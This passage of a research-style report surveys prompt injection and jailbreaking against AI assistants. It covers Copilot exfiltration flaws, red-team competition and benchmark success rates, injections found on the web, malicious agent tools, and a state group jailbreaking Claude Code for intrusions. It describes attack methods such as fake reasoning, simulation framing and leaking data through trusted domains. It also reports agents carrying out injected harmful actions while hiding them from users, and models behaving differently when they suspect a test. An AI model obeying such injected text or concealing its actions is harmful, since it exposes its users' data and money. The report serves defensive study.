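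| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Link with a prewritten prompt | One | Name, location, chat history | About 5 months (August 2025 to January 2026) | Only the researchers' demonstration |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Link with a prewritten prompt | One | Emails, login codes, calendar, files | Report date not published; patched June 2026 | None reported |
| CoSnitch | Copilot | Link with a prewritten prompt; web page for the memory attack | One for the link | Chats and connected Gmail, Drive and calendar; saved memory | About 8 months (December 2025 to August 2026) | Only the researchers' demonstration |
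| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Zero | Emails, documents and other data the user can open | 4 to 7 weeks for the code interpreter; 12 to 16 weeks for the other two | None |

The ReLeak figures are ranges because Punto Informatico gives only the period in which the researchers reported the flaws, July 29 to August 20. Microsoft patched the code interpreter on September 17 and the other two exits on November 11 and 15.

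These repair times are a poor measure of how hard each company tried. Changing one filter is quicker than changing how an assistant saves memories, and a company may block most of an attack long before it finishes the repair, as Microsoft seems to have done with EchoLeak. Still, for several months at a time, users depended on nobody else finding the same flaw. That protection is weaker than it used to be, because if a research team can use AI agents to search Copilot for new ways to get data out, a criminal can too.

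The last column also needs some caution, because victims of this kind of attack have little to notice. EchoLeak would have looked at most like a broken image, and ShadowLeak would have left no trace on the company's own systems. A lack of customer complaints is therefore weaker evidence that no attack took place than it would be for ransomware. The assistant's provider has the best evidence, because the requests start from its servers or pass through them.

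### Old flaws with a new use

On their own, the web flaws in these attacks were fairly minor. A service that fetches images from any address is of little use to a data thief unless the address contains something secret. In SearchLeak, the model could search the mailbox with the victim's access rights and write what it found into the address, so a weakness that might otherwise have been ignored for years became a way to steal mail. Varonis makes much the same point and adds that every step in the attack was necessary. Without the injected prompt there would have been no image, without the race condition the browser would not have requested it, and without Bing the policy would have blocked the request.

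A defender has to break only one link in the chain, but layered safeguards give less protection against attackers who can study each one than against attackers who rely on luck. If three safeguards each let through 10% of attacks, independently of one another, only one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three. But the researchers studied each safeguard in turn until they found something it always missed, and the whole chain then worked reliably enough to demonstrate. Reddy and Gujral still recommend layers of defence, and the extra layers did slow the researchers down. In EchoLeak, because of the content security policy, the researchers had to search through Microsoft's services for one they could use.

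The repeated use of trusted domains to leak data is harder to excuse. The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. A year later, SearchLeak used Bing to send data out. Microsoft patched that in June 2026, and within about ten weeks Cato had reported another attack in which Bing passed on the data. Even if the two attacks used different Bing features, the policy had trusted the whole domain when only some of its services were safe. Varonis recommends treating any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaking data. After EchoLeak, this would have meant checking one published list.

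SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* blames the pattern on the models' inability to tell instructions from data, which leaves companies adding guardrails one at a time to limit the consequences. After ReLeak, Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak, and that new features were adding ways to leak data through the same weakness. Two of the three ways used in ReLeak fit the point about new features, since an assistant that only answers questions can't save documents and has no code interpreter to escape from.

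Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft did more after EchoLeak than block one address. It reportedly began removing certain links and images from incoming mail before Copilot reads it, and introduced options to keep outside email out of some of Copilot's work. The second measure addresses the underlying problem more directly, but an assistant that ignores outside email will also miss what customers and suppliers have written. A rising number of published flaws is poor evidence that Copilot has become less secure, since more people are now looking for flaws, with better tools.

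### Scores and interests

Severity ratings for the same flaw can differ. Varonis and Microsoft both called SearchLeak critical, but Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives the NVD's score as 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the gap to Microsoft counting the click as an action by the victim, which lowers the score, while the NVD did not. However, The Next Web found 6.5 in both records, so the NVD may have revised its entry.

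Microsoft gave EchoLeak a much higher severity score than the independent database did, although a company that has to fix a flaw might be expected to play it down. Microsoft's scores also don't seem to closely follow the number of clicks an attack needs. CoSnitch received 8.8 and SearchLeak 6.5, although one click was enough to steal data in both. CoSnitch's effect on saved memory may explain some of the difference. The code interpreter flaw in ReLeak received 8.6, and the records for the other two were not yet public when Cato announced them.

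The companies that found these flaws also sell security products. In the account of EchoLeak, Ravia states that no existing public product dealt with the problem, and ends by recommending protective software that Aim Labs had developed. Varonis ends its report on SearchLeak by offering a product demonstration, and predicts that such flaws will become "the backbone of enterprise attacks". These cases do not yet support that forecast. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, treats SearchLeak as a research demonstration and mentions no active exploitation.

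Microsoft acknowledged and patched the flaws, so their existence is not in doubt. But security companies have a commercial interest in publicizing successful attacks and little reason to describe failed ones, so the published cases cannot show how often an attempt on Copilot succeeds.

The cases are also a poor basis for ranking the products. Five of the six in the table concern Microsoft's assistants, but two teams found all five, one at Varonis and the other at Aim Security and later Cato. Both teams returned to a product they already knew. If they had spent the same two years on Gemini or ChatGPT, the table might look quite different.

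## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

In recent tests of indirect injection, well under 1% of single attempts succeeded against the most resistant models, and about 3% succeeded against a leading OpenAI model. An attacker who can keep trying succeeds much more often. Results also depend heavily on the test. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in one of Anthropic's tests and 29.7% in another.

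### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The models appeared under random names so that participants could not pick the one with the worst reputation.

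In 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, finance or health care. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Participants saw a conversation already in progress and wrote one piece of outside text for the agent to read. In most scenarios, they won only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

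Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, an attack also had to be hidden from the user, which lowered these figures considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply met the judge's criteria in only about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, that share was 24%. If an agent sent private data and then mentioned it to the user, the attack counted as a failure, even though the data had already left.

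The denominator matters just as much. Participants could try out an attack before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Only 0.5% of individual attempts against Opus 4.5 worked, but participants collectively found at least one working attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). They found one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These scenario counts exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

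Attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because its scenarios were based on real transcripts, which probably looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the difference reflects the realism of the scenarios more than the safety of coding agents. The order also varied between models. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both most vulnerable in computer use, at 1.1% and 16.2% respectively.

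### Attacks that work on other models

An attacker often doesn't know which model a victim's assistant uses, so Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, but 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5.

Attacks transferred mostly from more resistant models to less resistant ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model they are targeting would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one available. One participant wrote 63 versions of an attack that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. With only small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

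Of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, inserting fake reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. This result agrees with the experiments by Ye and colleagues on text written in the style of a model's own reasoning. But most of the models in the competition ran with their reasoning modes off, and the strategy may work differently when they are on.

Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could see which tools the agent had already used. The salesman writing to Maya would have to guess all of this. The organisers had also asked developers to turn off extra filters. But participants had only a single turn, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn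 attacks. That is reasonable for hidden attacks, but not for all harmful actions, because the rates exclude actions that the agent's reply revealed.

### From one attempt to fifteen

Gray Swan and its partners later built a fixed benchmark from a new round of attacks. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that an attacker had a 0.2% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once in 15.

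As with repeated jailbreak attempts, if each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2% and k = 15, this gives 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, which is 1.5 times the measured 2.0%. The table shows the same comparison for two other models.

| Model | One attempt, measured | 15 attempts, calculated | 15 attempts, measured |
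|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding could account for much of the gap for Opus 5, because a true rate of 0.15% would also be reported as 0.2% and would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. It cannot explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. A more likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios were impossible to break and that each attempt on the last one had a 5.6% chance of success. The average for one attempt would be 5.6% ÷ 28 = 0.2%, which matches the measured rate. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance in the weak scenario, for an average of 2.1% across all 28. The formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to attack, when most of the extra attempts go to scenarios where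 nothing works. It also overestimates when attempts resemble one another, since an idea that has failed once will often fail again.

Another test of Opus 5 produced nearly the same result as this invented example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If the risk had been spread evenly across scenarios, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in roughly two-thirds of them.

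An average can therefore mislead the owner of an assistant in either direction. The risk is small even at the 200th attempt if their set-up resembles the 13 safe scenarios, but far above 0.54% if it resembles the weak one. The salesman could send Maya a differently worded price list every week, and her risk depends on how her own assistant handles his emails.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an older Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The newer benchmark used different attacks, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure progress between the two models.

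Attackers can also repeat an attempt across many victims. Anthropic points out that one injection on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it. If 100,000 assistants read it and each had a 0.2% chance of following it, the attacker could expect about 200 successes. The actual number might be far higher or almost zero, because assistants running the same model on the same page will tend to respond the same way.

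### Comparing developers

On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's models did better than all the others reported. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 (20.0% against 20.8%), and two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

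Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, and its staff helped design the original competition. But its test setup did not favour its own models, because it tested Claude without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included some. Anthropic says Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable, because participants had used that model to develop the attacks. Attacks developed on a model are bound to include many that work on it.

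Developers do not publish the same measurements, so buyers have few ways to compare their models. VentureBeat notes that outside testers of GPT-5.2 saw jailbreak success rise from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations of several turns, and that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. Some developers of open-weight models have begun to commission injection tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Gray Swan injection test and a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks.

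### With and without safeguards

Anthropic also tested its models in three settings against attackers who refine their methods. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models had their reasoning modes on. The attacker made 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests and ten in the browser test. The safeguards were filters that inspect tool results for injections. The browser test added a classifier that can also block dangerous tool calls.

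| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, model alone | 7.03% (23/40) | 0.31% (7/40) | 0.45% (8/40) | 0.56% (13/40) |
| Coding, with safeguards | 2.09% (15/40) | 0.09% (5/40) | 0.41% (11/40) | 0.18% (4/40) |
| Computer use, model alone | 7.14% (7/14) | 2.25% (4/14) | 0.82% (4/14) | 0.54% (1/14) |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 5.11% (8/14) | 1.46% (4/14) | 0.46% (3/14) | 0.25% (1/14) |
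| Browser, model alone | 31.5% (81/129) | 0.93% (9/129) | 29.7% (71/129) | 3.70% (11/129) |
| Browser, with safeguards | 0.08% (1/129) | 0% (0/129) | 0% (0/129) | 0% (0/129) |

Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in every setting. The safeguards made the largest difference in the browser, where they stopped nearly every attack, even against the two models that were easy to hijack without them. Elsewhere their effect was uneven. For Mythos 5 in the coding test, they barely changed the share of attempts that succeeded, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11.

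The browser results produced two different news stories. In May, VentureBeat reported that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the opposite view, based on the zero result. Anthropic ran the test in its Cowork product, which always has at least the filters on, so the 31.5% describes a set-up that customers never use. The figure still matters to builders who put the same model in another product, which may have no such filters.

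The zero is impressive, but it covers only 1,290 attempts in 129 scenarios. If attackers could break 2.3% of all similar scenarios, a sample of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The result also applies only to the strongest set of safeguards, called auto mode. Earlier in the year, Willison described an attack on auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool. Johann Rehberger, who discovered the attack, said it worked 80% of the time. The browser test covered a different product, but the attack shows that an independent expert working on one target can find something a broad test misses.

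Turning on a model's reasoning mode had no consistent effect. For Opus 4.8 without safeguards, it cut the attack success rate in the coding test from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised the rate in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A rate measured in one mode therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in the other.

### Old attacks and new ones

A low success rate against a fixed list of attacks may mean only that the list is out of date. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reported a test of agent hijacking, its term for indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. Against the same agent, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new attack 81%. The agent's model is now long out of date, but Dziemian and colleagues cite later work in which adaptive attacks defeated defences with reported attack success rates of zero.

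By this standard, the Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed test. It reruns attacks that people developed on other models in early 2026, so it may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 5. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models for research. If developers train later models on such attacks, a benchmark with similar ones will overstate those models' resistance to new attacks.

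Anthropic's tests with automated attackers are harder to pass, though they differ in how closely the attacker adapted to the model. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimised its attacks directly on the test scenarios. In the coding test, it was trained on an earlier set of models and then used against the new ones, so an attacker trained on Opus 5 might do better than 0.56%. Real attackers seldom get 200 attempts at a known scenario, and each failure increases their risk of detection. Anthropic used to supplement such tests with a bug bounty on the newest model, but was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

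Tests can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might treat a strange email more warily than it would in real use, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, so this is a smaller concern for its figures.

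### Whole tasks in a terminal

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates than the competition did. The researchers tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, giving them 40 tasks such as fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. They hid 56 kinds of attack in places the agents would come across while working, including file names, configuration files and the output of other programs. The attacks' goals included stealing login keys, creating administrator accounts and corrupting data. Attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of the 26,220 runs that had no added defence, out of 41,824 runs in total. The rate ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model.

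The lowest figure in that range belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that many of its runs stopped early because they hit a spending limit, so the figure is not evidence that the model resisted the attacks. The highest belongs to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, a small model built for speed. Many of the other models were also small or old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the attacks did not have to stay hidden from the user. Both differences help to explain why the average is so far above the competition's 3.2%.

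The measured success rate also depended on how successes were identified. The 19.6% comes from a language model judge that read a record of each run and decided whether the injection had influenced the agent. A program that checked for physical traces, such as a stolen file or a changed password, found an average of 15.4%. The two methods disagreed widely for some models. For Sonnet 4.6, the program's figure was 11.4%, more than three times the judge's. People who checked a sample of the runs found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

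The rates also depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test program, which gives the agent only a command line, and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the rest would probably have failed if repeated in the test program too, because a successful attack doesn't always work twice. Still, the benchmark's percentages may not apply to commercial tools.

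### Are more capable models safer?

There is only weak evidence that more capable models are better at recognising tricks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against models with higher scores (r = −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Nguyen and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship (r = −0.28) using a different test of knowledge and reasoning.

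Among models from the same developer, the more capable ones are sometimes harder to attack and sometimes easier. In the competition, the most capable of the Claude 4.5 models was the hardest to hijack, with success rates of 0.5% for attacks on Opus, 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku. In the INFUSE tests, attacks succeeded about three times as often on GPT-5 (26.3%) as on the much smaller GPT-5 Nano (8.4%). In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 was about 30 times as vulnerable as the less capable Sonnet 5.

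Newer models have often resisted attacks better than the ones they replaced. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. In the INFUSE tests, the success rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-5 to 12.6% for GPT-5.4. The newer models were also more capable, but the exceptions suggest that capability was not the main reason. Dziemian and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to how each developer trains its models, and the UK AI Security Institute concluded the same about jailbreaks.

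A model's capability can make a successful attack harder to notice. GPT-5 often carried out an injected instruction as if it were a necessary step in the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, so the user would usually have received finished work and had little reason to check how the agent had done it.

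## Who uses these attacks outside the laboratory?

Most of the prompt injections that researchers have found on the public web come from website owners who want to disrupt AI crawlers, joke with them or promote a business. Ordinary companies have also used injections to get assistants to recommend them, and a large cloud provider used them to question the agents calling its service. Criminals have set traps for agents that can spend money, but researchers who searched the web have reported no confirmed theft. The evidence of harm is stronger for jailbreaks. In 2025, hackers misled Claude into doing much of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations.

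Reports of attacks "in the wild" often include researchers' demonstrations. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) covers a white paper in which the security company Noma matches patterns of risk to named incidents. One incident, ForcedLeak, was a flaw in Salesforce's assistant that Noma's researchers found and demonstrated. Like the flaws in Copilot and ChatGPT described earlier, it had no known victims. Another was a real attack, in which someone contributed code to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, with instructions for it to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said no customer's resources were affected.

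### Four searches of the web

The largest search, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added results from two services that scan the internet for servers. In April 2026, Google published a search of several editions of the same archive. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own monitoring data. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites.

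| Search | What it covered | Cases found | Main aims | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two scanning services | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Disrupting AI systems, protecting content, exposing bots | Only in the researchers' own tests |
| Google | Archives of 2–3 billion pages each | No total published | Pranks, guidance for summaries, promotion, deterring AI agents | None reported |
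| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | 12 cases described, no total published | Irrelevant output, deleting data, passing ad review | None reported |
| Sewani | Live sites containing typical injection phrases | 10 | Payments, deletion, stealing keys, blocking answers, promotion | None reported |

In the first study, the researchers confirmed injections on only 9,676 of the 1.2 billion archived pages, or about one in 124,000. The site's own operator had written 81% of these injections, while comments and other user contributions made up less than 2%. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, so the injections look more like standing notices than a short criminal campaign.

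More than half of the injections (8,469) were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, such as a list of random numbers. Instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text made up 4,093, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for instance by getting any AI filling in a form to include a particular word. A total of 1,521 were promotional, including 48 on behalf of job applicants. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those were requests for just the system prompt. Some injections count towards more than one of these totals.

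Google found a similar mixture. It searched for typical phrases, had Gemini sort the matches and then checked the results by hand, because most matches were articles explaining prompt injection. The few attempts to steal data were cruder than attacks that researchers had published in 2025, and the example Google shows came from a site owner running an experiment. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no underlying numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

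The security companies' examples look more alarming. Unit 42 found pages with instructions for AI agents to delete a database, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Its most convincing case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injections, hidden in different ways, to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The scammer evidently thought this worth the effort, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system.

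Unit 42 rates an attack's severity by its intended effect, not its chance of success, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to produce irrelevant output, as in one blog's instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times.

The PayPal page also appears in Forcepoint's collection, so adding the two sets of cases together would count it twice. Sewani considers it ready for immediate use against agents with payment access. Several of the other nine seem less serious. One contains a request for a poem about corn, and another a request for repeated mentions of cows. A third is labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as cover in case someone inspects the code, though the page may really be a joke. The page with the request for a secret key also contains the word "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking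 puzzle.

Sewani argues that identical wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. But people also copy jokes and anti-crawler notices from one another, and in the academic study 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

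### Whether they would work

The academic researchers tested 100 of the injections they had found on 13 models. They gave each model the affected page in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models given plain text did so most often, in 8% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the closed commercial models across all formats. Some of the low rates overstate the models' resistance, because full web pages were often too long for those models to produce a usable answer. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

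A summarising model cannot send money, so this test reveals little about the pages that demand payment. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports a more relevant test from July 2026 by Zscaler, another security company. Zscaler had found two live websites with hidden instructions for agents. One posed as the download page for a Python code library and told any visiting agent to pay a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, worth a few dollars. Human visitors also saw a demand for payment.

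Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a cryptocurrency wallet and ran it in a closed environment with 26 different models. Four of them made the payment that the attacker's page requested: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories linked to similar traps. This case is better evidence of criminal intent than a hidden joke. Investigators can rarely check whether such a trap has worked, but here they could examine the attacker's real wallet. It had received some payments, but none for the amount requested, which suggests that the trap had not worked.

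### What the searches miss

Google, Forcepoint and the academic researchers all began by searching for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. Scam-like injections, like the linen salesman's earlier paragraph about a "comparison desk", don't need these phrases, so the searches would have missed them even on a public page. The academic researchers classed 99% of the injections in their study as direct attempts to replace the model's task, but that figure is partly a result of their search method.

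The salesman would also have sent his paragraph by email, which archives of the public web don't include. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A malicious site can show its injection only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. The counts are therefore minimums, and they probably miss the most skilful attackers.

Successful thefts are also hard to count, because the victim of an attack like EchoLeak may not notice it, and a company that discovers a theft might not announce it.

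The published cases are biased in the other direction. Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Unit 42 lists four of its company's products before its first example. Google has some interest in a calmer account because it wants people to use its agents. The academic researchers had no product to promote and published their totals and method, so their study is the best guide to what is on the open web, though a poor one to what is in people's inboxes.

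### Planting recommendations

Companies have so far used injection most openly in the "Summarize with AI" links described earlier, through which they tell a visitor's assistant to remember them as trusted sources. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one of the businesses was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts put an entire advertisement into the assistant's memory, with product features and selling points.

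A company doesn't need technical skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons and are marketed as a way to get cited in future AI answers. The businesses may see this as a new form of search engine optimisation, but a visitor who clicks the button has asked only for a summary, not for a lasting change in what the assistant recommends.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instruction. It could no longer reproduce some earlier attacks on Copilot. The count covers only links in email, so it leaves out buttons that people click while browsing. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since the post includes search queries for customers of its security software. Still, these practices come from identifiable businesses, which makes them easier to interpret than anonymous text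 on a web page.

### Alibaba Cloud's questions to agents

In December 2026, a developer in China reported that Alibaba Cloud was injecting prompts into its customers' agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), an agent had been using the company's official command-line tool normally for about an hour when its queries began to fail. Some of the error responses contained a long request to the agent, written in English, for the computer's login name and public IP address, the email address attached to the developer's code, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

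The developer provided none of this and tried to find out where the text came from. A separate program that verified the server's certificate received the same response, but only when its request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. This suggests that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's servers and not from a tampered copy of the tool. The developer ran the checks on a single computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

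Alibaba Cloud then confirmed it in a statement on December 2, saying that frequent calls by an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure and that it would use the details only for security. The company promised to take such measures only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the prompt after a single request. The company has not said whether it received data from any agent.

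A cloud provider has good reason to find out what is flooding its servers with requests, but Alibaba Cloud asked the agent, which might have answered without the customer ever seeing the questions. An agent also has more reason to trust an error message from an official tool than text on an unknown website. Blocking suspicious sites would not have helped, because the developer had chosen this service.

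### Suspect tools and skills

Attackers can also publish a harmful tool and wait for people to connect it. Besides MCP servers, many agents now accept "skills", which are files of instructions for doing a particular job. In November 2026, Ox Security, which sells software security products, published an analysis of 542,207 components from four sources: MCP servers, agent skills and two large public registries of ordinary code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills.

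These are shares of the items that Ox had already flagged, not of everything it examined. If Ox had flagged one server in 100, 22% of the flagged servers would be about one in 450 of all the servers it examined. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of the skills, presumably the flagged ones. Some of these instructions might be legitimate, such as those for uploading a finished report.

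Ox's findings on who controls the tools are more useful to a buyer. Ox found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where outsiders could not verify the code. It could identify a source owner for only 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of the packages in npm, a registry of JavaScript code. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) covers an earlier scan of 15,465 public MCP servers, in which Ox found that the marketplaces listing them did no vetting and that some servers were at expired domains. Anyone who registers an expired domain can take over the address that agents still use.

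Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports a separate count by the antivirus company ESET, which looked at 900,000 skills. The number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. On these figures, ESET blocked about one skill in 300 as malicious. Part of the increase may reflect the growing number of skills.

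Some malicious tools attack the user's computer rather than the model. In a campaign called FakeGit, criminals created about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories to spread ordinary malware, and more than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). The criminals were exploiting people's interest in AI tools, and the malware could infect a computer without deceiving an assistant.

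### Criminals' interest in injection

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. The security company Bitsight studied 16 underground forums and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% between February and August, according to Help Net Security. But that figure combines all three topics, and people outside the forums were also talking more about agents. The evidence supports growing interest in injection, but it doesn't show a wave of successful attacks.

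Jailbreaking remains the forums' biggest AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three-quarters over the same period.

### Espionage with Claude

The best-known misuse through jailbreaking is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to hacking tools and jailbroke it by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

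The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A chatbot without tools could only have advised the hackers. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

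Other security researchers criticised the report because it contained none of the usual technical evidence, such as the attackers' network addresses, that would let them check the account or look for the same group elsewhere. Ars Technica quoted experts who doubted that the hackers had got a model to do so much work on its own when other users struggled to. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own, and it depends on how one measures work, since a few human decisions can matter more than thousands of automated steps. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

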